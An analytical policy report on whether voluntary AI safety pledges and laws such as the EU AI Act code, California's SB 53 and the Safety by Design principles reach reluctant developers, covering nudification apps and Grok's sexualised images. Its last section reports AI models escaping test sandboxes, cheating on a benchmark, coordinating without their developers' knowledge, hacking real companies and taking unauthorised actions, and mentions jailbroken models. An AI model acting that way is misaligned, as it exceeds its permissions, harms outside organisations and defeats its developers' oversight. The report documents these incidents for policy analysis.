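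Hugging Face is the most interesting of the new names because it hosts models and could act as a gatekeeper. People already use it to share models whose safeguards they have removed. But the Paris Call's specific duties apply to frontier model developers, and it does not require hosts to test or refuse models that others upload.

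## The European code of practice and the American state laws

A company that ignored the Paris Call took on no new duties, but a developer that refuses to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is still bound by the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require no signature and apply to any developer above a certain size.

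### What a signature is worth

The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based elsewhere must also appoint a representative in the EU.

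Heavier duties apply only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can dispute this, and the Commission can apply the same label to a model below this threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The developer of a systemic-risk model must try to provoke dangerous behaviour from it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

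The code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties that apply to all developers, and its safety and security chapter covers the heavier ones. A signatory can cite the code to show how it complies with the law. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may reduce fines for those that have. A non-signatory has the same legal duties but must show for itself how its measures meet them, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

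This resembles American children's privacy law, where members of a certification programme get gentler treatment. But in Europe the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, checks signatories itself, so no private certifier earns a fee from the firms it judges.

The code has some weaknesses. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only if that would help assess or reduce the risks. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, although they must still comply with the Act.

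### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories on the first list. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, with xAI listed separately. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were still on it, so the list did not get shorter because the big developers withdrew.

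xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either, and none of the three seems to have explained its position publicly.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, which Mondaq's *AI Act* quotes in part. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act required. Like a group of large European companies, he also feared that the rules would hold back the development and use of advanced AI in Europe.

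The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the code gives up the clearest way to show that it obeys the law. The other complaint is more plausible, because a voluntary code can ask for particular measures where the Act sets only a general duty. Meta may therefore have judged that it could satisfy the Act with less work, which would give even a careful company a reason to refuse.

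Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and continued doing business in Europe. But the Commission openly offered to go easier on signatories, so a signature is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the code.

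Signing is also only a rough guide to how careful a developer is. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, the five that signed the safety chapter average 1.59 out of 4.3, and the other four average 0.89. Four companies picked at random from the nine would average 0.89 or lower about one time in eight (15 of 126 possible draws). Meta, which did not sign, outscored two signatories, xAI and last-placed Mistral. Unlike in the Seoul and Paris cases, Meta kept its legal duties even though it did not sign.

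### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Act's duties for model developers began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market on that date. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

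The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that these covered protection against model theft, access for outside testers, and monitoring of how models are used after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright.

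Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but she said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. This fits the promise to question non-signatories more closely, but a company can refuse to sign the code and still talk to the office. It is therefore unclear whether Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai received a request.

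Both companies named in public reports are signatories. Euronews reported in October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents and what they had changed as a result (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

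There is no public record of enforcement against a named non-signatory, or of the Commission fining a developer under these rules, ordering it to change a model or compelling it to hand one over for evaluation. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

Four months is a short time for such cases. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission fined nobody in the first year of its proceedings against large online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission says its enforcement team prefers to start with technical talks with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

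The office may also have too few people to do much more. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 staff, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. According to the same report, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it may not cover a model that escapes from such a test. Campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to let the office use its full powers. They also want it to be able to verify what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties rest largely on the developers' own declarations.

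Under the Act, if a developer facing an order proposes its own measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can accept them and make them legally binding. Breaking them could then lead to a fine, unlike breaking the voluntary promises made in Seoul, in Paris or at the White House.

### Three states without a sign-up sheet

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. If the developer's yearly revenue, including its affiliates', also exceeds $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These include a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

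The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside testers took part.

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A model escaping its developer's control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so many computer break-ins would not qualify. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer.

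New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Large frontier developers will have to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which starts at the same time, is similar but adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will be compulsory, unlike those in the White House Accord.

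The American fines are much smaller than the European ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. Even for the smallest company classed as large, $1 million is no more than 0.2% of revenue. A state could pursue several violations at once, and a lawsuit over unsafe conduct would embarrass a company, but the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to delay a profitable model.

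### Four developers and the rules that reach them

The thresholds now matter more than the signature lists because they determine which developers have any duties. The companies below are invented, and each offers its model in both the EU and California.

| Developer | Calculations used | Yearly revenue | Duties under the AI Act | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | All, including safety | All, including a safety framework |
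| Small US start-up | 3 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | All, including safety | None |
| Foreign developer of a free open-weight model | 5 × 10²⁴ | $100 million | Copyright policy and training-data summary | None |
| Firm that modifies another company's model | 10²⁴, on top of the original 3 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | None as a model developer | None as a frontier developer |

All of these rules cover the large laboratory. The two systems differ most in how they treat the start-up, because the EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of California's and does not depend on revenue. If the start-up trained a larger model and crossed California's threshold too, it would have to publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents. It still would not need a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million, and the law's fines would not apply to it.

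Revenue measures a company's ability to bear the cost of regulation, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's model is. A start-up with rich investors can pay for an enormous training run long before it has many customers.

The foreign developer avoids most of the rules because its model took less computing power to train. The EU also exempts some open-weight developers from keeping technical documentation for regulators if they release the model under a free licence. A licence that charges for commercial use or restricts companies with many users does not qualify. Exempt developers also do not have to appoint an EU representative, so regulators may have no one in the EU to question. These exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models.

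DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how capable a model can be below these lines. DeepSeek reported that the model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The standard estimate is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's. Later Chinese models may well have exceeded the EU's threshold. But as training becomes more efficient, a given level of ability takes fewer calculations to reach, so increasingly capable models fall below any fixed threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually, which California's definition does not allow.

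The firm that modifies someone else's model is the hardest case. The Commission treats it as a new developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁶. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. California's law likewise covers only developers that used enough computing power themselves.

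This rule makes sense because thousands of businesses adapt models for harmless purposes, few of them could do the paperwork of a frontier laboratory, and the original developer keeps its own duties. But a person who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and republishes it escapes both sets of rules. Most makers of apps for fake nudes escape them too, though the EU has a separate ban that addresses those apps.

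So the laws mainly extend coverage to large companies that had refused a particular promise. They do much less to reach small developers and people who modify models, whom the voluntary commitments also missed.

### Did companies act because the law was coming?

If law reaches reluctant developers, we would expect them to have published or improved their safety frameworks as the deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute linked fuller frameworks to these deadlines, which fits that prediction, but developers may have expanded them for other reasons.

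xAI is a useful case because it had missed a deadline of its own. It had signed the Seoul commitments, and its draft framework of February 2025 promised a revised version within three months. The finished framework came only on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the EU's duties began. The timing suggests that the law succeeded where the company's own promise had failed. However, xAI had also faced a public scandal that July, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, and that could have prompted the company to finish the document.

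Anthropic's conduct is easier to attribute to a law, because it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, days before the law took effect. But Anthropic had published its first safety policy in 2023, when no law required it to, so the new framework doesn't show that laws reach reluctant developers.

Meta is better evidence of the laws' effect, because it described its risk assessments more fully in 2026 despite refusing to sign the European code. It still had to prepare for both the AI Act and SB 53. But the laws may not be the reason, since Meta had promised a safety framework at Seoul and published one before either law required it. The fuller descriptions could also reflect more capable models, which have more risks to describe, or customers' demand for safety documents.

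However, the number of Seoul signatories with a published framework was the same in December 2025 as in March, although the EU's duties had begun by then. Mistral signed the European code but had still not published a full framework by mid-2026. The code may explain this, since it lets a signatory give its framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full. If so, counting public documents would understate the law's effect.

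Virkkunen said the 30 or more companies that received copyright questions from the Commission had either not published the required form about their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. The Act had applied for a year by then, though without enforcement. Some of the companies may have had only older models, which have until 2027 to comply, but the number suggests that many firms respond to a legal duty not yet backed by penalties much as they do to a voluntary commitment.

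More detailed safety documents do not always contain firmer promises. The leading developers retreated from their pledges to pause while legal deadlines were approaching. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework and makes non-compliance punishable, but it lets the company decide what level of risk should stop a release. A company can therefore lower its standards and stay within the law if it publishes the change and its reasons.

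The reports that companies send to regulators may be the best evidence of a legal effect. The Act obliges developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about its agents. No voluntary commitment had given an authority the power to demand details missing from a report and fine a company for a misleading answer. The Commission would not give the date of OpenAI's report, so it is unclear how promptly the company filed it.

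### Cost, rigidity and withheld products

Mandatory rules can cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. The American laws largely avoid this by reserving their main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford to write a framework. Complying with several state laws adds some work, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day limit too.

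The objection is stronger in Europe, where a start-up with a sufficiently large model has the same safety duties as Google. Fines can reach €15 million, even if that exceeds the start-up's yearly revenue. The reply is that a model's danger does not depend on its maker's income. The Commission also has discretion over the size of fines and has said it will take a proportionate approach.

Christoph raises a different worry, that developers might produce paperwork that satisfies the law but gives regulators little information about safety. Some reviews of chemical firms had the same weakness. The remedy is the Commission's power to examine a model directly, if it has enough skilled staff to do so.

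A second objection is that law changes more slowly than AI. A computing threshold can become outdated within a few years, and legislators may take longer than that to agree on a new one. The EU has partly allowed for this by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate individual models. The Commission will also review the code at least every two years, and technical standards are eventually supposed to replace it. But this flexibility leaves companies unsure what next year's rules will require, which was part of Meta's complaint.

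Companies can also respond to strict rules by keeping products out of a market. In 2024 Meta blamed unpredictable regulation for its decision to withhold new open-weight image-interpreting models from the EU. But the AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply, and Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about using people's personal data for training. The decision therefore shows that companies do sometimes withhold products, but not that safety rules caused Meta to do so.

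Europeans lose something when a developer keeps a useful model out of the EU. But if the developer does so because it cannot show that the model is safe, the rule has worked as intended, as it does when a drug regulator refuses an unproven medicine. This argument works less well for open-weight models, because a developer can decline to license its model in the EU but release it elsewhere. Anyone in Europe can then download a copy, and the Commission could not retrieve those copies even if it ordered a recall.

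## Pledges against AI-made child abuse images and fake nudes

Most makers of apps for fake nudes fall below the computing thresholds in European and American law, but two pledges from 2024 dealt directly with sexual images. A website that hosted some of the riskiest image models joined one of them. xAI joined neither, and its chatbot Grok later produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days.

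### What the companies promised

In April 2024 Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human announced a set of principles called Safety by Design. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists the first ten signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thorn (2024) reports that Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July.

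Safety by Design covers only the abuse of children. In September the White House (2024) announced commitments that also covered sexual images of adults made without their consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to keep such images out of their training data. All except Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, also made one promise about testing and another about nude images.

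| Stage | Safety by Design | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Find, remove and report abuse images; deal with the risk of combining pictures of children with adult sexual content | Keep abuse images out; remove nude images "when appropriate" |
| Testing | Test whether models can produce abuse images, as far as the law allows | Test models repeatedly |
| Release | Combat abusive requests, let users report problems, develop ways to identify AI-made images | Nothing specific |
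| Hosting | Assess models before hosting them; remove abusive models and "nudifying" services | Nothing specific |
| Progress reports | Promised | None listed |

The White House commitments probably had little added effect. Half the signatories had almost no hazard of this kind to reduce, because Anthropic and Cohere sold no image generator at the time and Common Crawl made no models. The other half could decide when removing nude images was appropriate. The announcement also listed steps by other companies, but some of these steps were existing practice. Meta, for instance, "continues to prohibit" the promotion of services that make abusive images.

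### Progress reports that nobody audited

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that signatories report every three months. Only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed. The other eight, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, chose to report once a year, so in the first year the public learned most about three of the smaller signatories.

*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) assessed Civitai and Metaphysic on nine points, using a survey the companies filled in themselves. Thorn did not check their answers.

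Metaphysic makes video effects for film studios. Its staff review every image, and nobody outside the company can use its models. Portnoff found no gaps on four of the eight points that applied to the company. Metaphysic had not begun regular testing for abuse, and in October 2024 it reported no further progress because it was busy raising money. It is an almost pure example of a careful firm joining a scheme, since its business model left very little hazard to reduce and the pledge changed little.

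Thorn later switched to annual reporting "for all companies who choose to participate" (Thorn, 2025). This is looser than the original promise, in which every signatory agreed to report. Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025) did cover all the signatories, but it too relied on data that Thorn had not verified.

### Civitai, the risky signatory

Civitai is a website where people share image models, some of which also run on its servers. It had gaps on six of the seven points that applied to it, all except the one on research. It still hosted versions of an older model that had been trained on data containing child abuse images and that researchers had confirmed could produce new ones. Civitai had put technical safeguards on models running on its own servers but did not require them for the models people downloaded. It also did not test new models before publishing them.

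The company probably wanted more than a good reputation when it signed, because it volunteered for quarterly reports that listed its failures, while Google and Meta had agreed only to annual ones. The evidence is mixed, though, since in October 2024 it reported no new progress, citing other priorities.

Civitai also made changes that matched the criticism. Portnoff had objected that it did not search its existing collection for dangerous models and banned nudifying tools only if they were advertised for use on real people. By January 2025 Civitai reported that it had removed 183 models optimised for making child abuse images and had explicitly prohibited nudifying tools. This is some of the better evidence that an AI pledge had an added effect, although the figures are Civitai's own. Civitai still did not assess models before hosting them.

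Other figures in the reports are hard to interpret. By January 2025 Civitai had detected over 252,000 prompts that broke its rules and filed 178 reports with America's national clearing house for missing and exploited children. Invoke had detected only 2,822 such prompts but reported all of them. Civitai counted reports of confirmed images, whereas Invoke reported the requests themselves, so the gap does not necessarily mean that Civitai was hiding anything. Without common definitions, nobody can use these numbers to compare the two companies.

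Payment companies may have influenced Civitai more than the pledge did. In May 2025 Civitai banned all content depicting real people, citing new laws and payment companies' demands. The ban went further than anything Civitai had reported to Thorn by January.

### Three million images from Grok

On 29 December 2025 Elon Musk's social network X added a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok. Many used it on pictures of real women and children, asking Grok to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis.

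The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about three million sexualised images in total. In The New York Times, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million sexualised images showed women. The estimates are compatible because the larger one also includes men and children and covers about two more days.

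SpaceDaily reported that the watchdog also estimated that 23,000 images appeared to depict children. That estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between about 18,000 and 28,000. Misjudged ages could widen the range further. "Sexualised" also includes people in swimwear, so not all of the three million images would be illegal to make.

xAI restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The first step reduced the number of people who could make the images but not what they could make. By then the British prime minister had called the situation disgusting, and Indonesia and Malaysia were among the countries that announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised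 images this month, research says*. Public outrage and the threat of losing whole countries probably explain why xAI acted within about two weeks, but the three million images predate its first restriction.

xAI had signed neither pledge. It is unclear whether anyone had asked it to, but Thorn had publicly invited all AI companies to join Safety by Design, and Invoke had done so three months after the launch. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, but those concern catastrophic risks. Under Safety by Design, it would have had to test the feature for its ability to produce abuse images of children. Ordinary users discovered the problem within days, so even a basic test would probably have found it.

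This does not prove that signatories' image tools are much safer. Grok posted its images publicly, where researchers could count them, while most image generators send theirs privately to the user. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for Google, Meta or OpenAI.

### The market for nudification apps

Some websites and apps exist mainly to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. There is no reliable count of them. For *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, published in Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) and Benjamin Shultz examined the ten most visited sites. Nine of them were still accessible in the EU when its ban took effect. They attracted more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. One person can visit many times, and not every visit produces an image.

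At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which signed neither pledge.

App stores are often the main route to nudification apps, and search engines are another, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Some sites also use well-known people to attract customers. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. For 22, they found "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. They found manipulated images still online for only eight, so the figure of 50 measures exposure to this market more than the number of people in surviving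 images.

Less is known about how the sites take payment. Eight of the ten in Indicator's test started processing a picture before asking for money, presumably to win paying customers. In May 2024 the White House's *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) called on payment processors and app stores to act. By September Cash App and Square were curbing payments to companies that produce or publish abusive images. But a site that loses one payment service can look for another, and neither company published figures on how many it had cut off.

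Some businesses that these sites depend on had signed Safety by Design. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites relied on Google, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. Signatories had promised to remove services that nudify children from their platforms and search results. The sites may not advertise themselves for use on children, but Portnoff had warned Civitai that people use the same tools on children's photographs. The advertisements are hard to reconcile with Meta's promise and its own rules, but one cannot tell from them how many others Meta had blocked.

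### The European ban

In July 2026 the EU added two prohibitions to its AI Act, which have applied since 2 December. They cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not offer a system in the EU if

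- making such material is the system's purpose, or
- people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose.

The ban applies regardless of a company's revenue or computing power, so it also covers small firms that build nudification apps on other companies' models. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

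Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU ban took effect. The only site that seemed to have gone was one operating under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). It may have closed for another reason, but we would expect this pattern if the law has most force over companies based in the EU. Shultz and colleagues had warned that most of the harm comes from small sites, many of them offshore. The first day is too early to judge the ban, because national authorities had barely had time to bring a case.

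Proving a violation will also be difficult. To avoid creating a fake nude of a real person, Mantzarlis and Shultz tested the ten sites with an AI-generated picture of someone who does not exist. No site rejected it because of its content. But the ban protects identifiable people, so accepting that picture was not necessarily illegal. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box saying they have consent. That is unlikely to be enough, because under the regulation a system intended for such images is expected to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators need either full access to the sites' processing or a lawful way to test them with donated photographs of real people.

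The ban excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts do not show, so it would not cover many of the bikini images that Grok made of adults. EDRi, a digital rights group, criticises lawmakers in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for rushing the prohibitions and for letting companies export systems that are illegal in the EU.

The Commission has more power over the large companies that help people find the apps. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want to go further and legally require app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

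American and British rules now require the removal of AI-made intimate images within 48 hours. These rules can limit how far an image spreads, but they apply only after someone has made it. Lawsuits can stop a site from operating. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024, and said in June 2025 that ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. Operators can reopen under another name, so the count probably overstates the lasting effect. Neither 2024 pledge could have shut down such sites directly, because none of the signatories ran one.

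### Did the signatories' work help anyone else?

Many developers train their models on Common Crawl's archive, so removing abuse images from it could protect all of them, including those who signed no pledge. However, Common Crawl's promise to source data responsibly included no target, and cleaning the archive now would not change models already trained. Such models can stay in use for a long time, as the older model on Civitai shows.

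Detection tools have spread only partly. Invoke uses a list from Thorn to recognise and block dangerous models. Civitai keeps an internal list of the models it has removed. This stops people from uploading them to Civitai again, but not to another host. Civitai struggled to get access to Microsoft's tool for recognising known abuse images, although Microsoft was a fellow signatory. In January 2025, Civitai was still not checking images against verified lists.

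Signatories that control how software and images are distributed have a better chance of affecting developers who did not sign. GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, banned tools designed for making intimate images without consent, and the ban applies even to programmers who have never heard of either pledge. Microsoft also began a pilot with the service StopNCII to remove from Bing's search results copies of images that victims had reported, whichever tool had made them. But xAI ran Grok on Musk's own network, so neither measure could have stopped people from using it there.

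The new European law may eventually spread the signatories' practices to other companies. Under the law, a company's safeguards are judged partly by whether they match the state of the art, and the examples given include cleaning training data, filtering requests and acting on reports of abuse. Signatories had promised much the same in 2024, and Thorn had always planned to press standards bodies and lawmakers to adopt these measures. If regulators treat the best signatories' safeguards as the standard, a company such as xAI will have to match them in Europe even if it never signs.

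## The security incidents of 2026: signatories or outsiders?

During tests in 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the real systems of outside organisations. All four companies had signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, so these break-ins do not fit well with the assumption that danger lies with firms that refuse to sign. Criminals and state-backed hackers also used AI to attack computers, but in many of those cases nobody has said whose model they used. The assumption does fit the episode in which Grok filled X with sexualised images, because xAI had signed neither pledge against such images.

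### Break-ins during tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a common exercise called "capture the flag", the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve secret information. Developers usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model to hack, to see what it can do without them. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model cannot reach real targets.

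OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had then entered the systems of the model host Hugging Face. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). In August OpenAI's researchers added that before the breach, without the company's knowledge, the models had used an internal message board to help each other with tasks.

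The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company found a day after it began the search and made public on 30 July. A fourth incident, from January, was found in August while staff were gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

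In all four cases Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but the exercises, built by a contractor called Irregular, were misconfigured and left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company, took login credentials and got into a database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

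In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend), but it changed its mind after a closer study. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate test built to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its checks before release.

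Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Irregular had mistakenly given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service, Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta promised a full account but at first disclosed almost nothing about the company its model had entered, CPO Magazine noted.

Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it guessed passwords in one case and used login details from public websites in the other two. Irregular said it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that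 Google reported no damage and did not consider the behaviour misaligned. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Still, Anthropic's first verdict was similar and a detailed analysis later contradicted it, so Google's verdict deserves some caution until Google publishes a detailed analysis of its own.

| Developer | Known incidents | When they happened | How the public learned |
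|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Disclosed 21 July | OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic | Four | January, and from April onwards | Anthropic's announcements |
| Meta | One | Disclosed 5 August | Meta's confirmation |
| Google | Three | May | Press report, then Google's confirmation |

The table is incomplete, since OpenAI disclosed further incidents over the summer. But eight of the nine incidents listed happened in Irregular's exercises. They are closer to one repeated mistake than to eight separate lapses, so they are weak evidence that signatories are careless in general. The contractor's mistake cannot explain every incident, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

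The commitments also contributed to the risk in one respect, because they include testing whether models can hack, and accidents can happen during these tests. Developers that run no such tests avoid this risk. The White House Accord calls for controls against this kind of break-in, but these cases predate it.

### Attacks by people using AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). On 22 September, Martin had written in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

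The attackers take software written for testing an organisation's defences and connect it to a language model, which then searches for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the most prominent of these tools is Artex. The NCSC said such attacks cost little because attackers combine the tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software use a model on its developer's servers, and the resellers illicitly sell that access to others. None of the weaknesses was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

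The NCSC does not specify in its account how many attackers used open models and how many bought access. Meta, Mistral and other Seoul signatories have released open-weight models too, so an open model used in an attack could have come from a signatory or an outsider. Resold access could also have been to either's model.

Individual cases are a little easier to sort into signatories and outsiders. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said that many of the groups it tracks get good enough results from older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In May, researchers at TrendAI found a lone Russian-speaking criminal using Google's Gemini through stolen access keys, according to Rankiteo's *Google: Russian Hacker Used Jailbroken Gemini*.

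Google described two attacks, but the published summaries do not identify the AI model used in either. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) describes a tool for getting past two-step logins, which Google stopped before its makers could use it widely. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group that built its attack software around a coding chatbot and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

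| Case | Model | Did its developer sign at Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Groups tracked by CrowdStrike | Older DeepSeek models, among others | DeepSeek did not |
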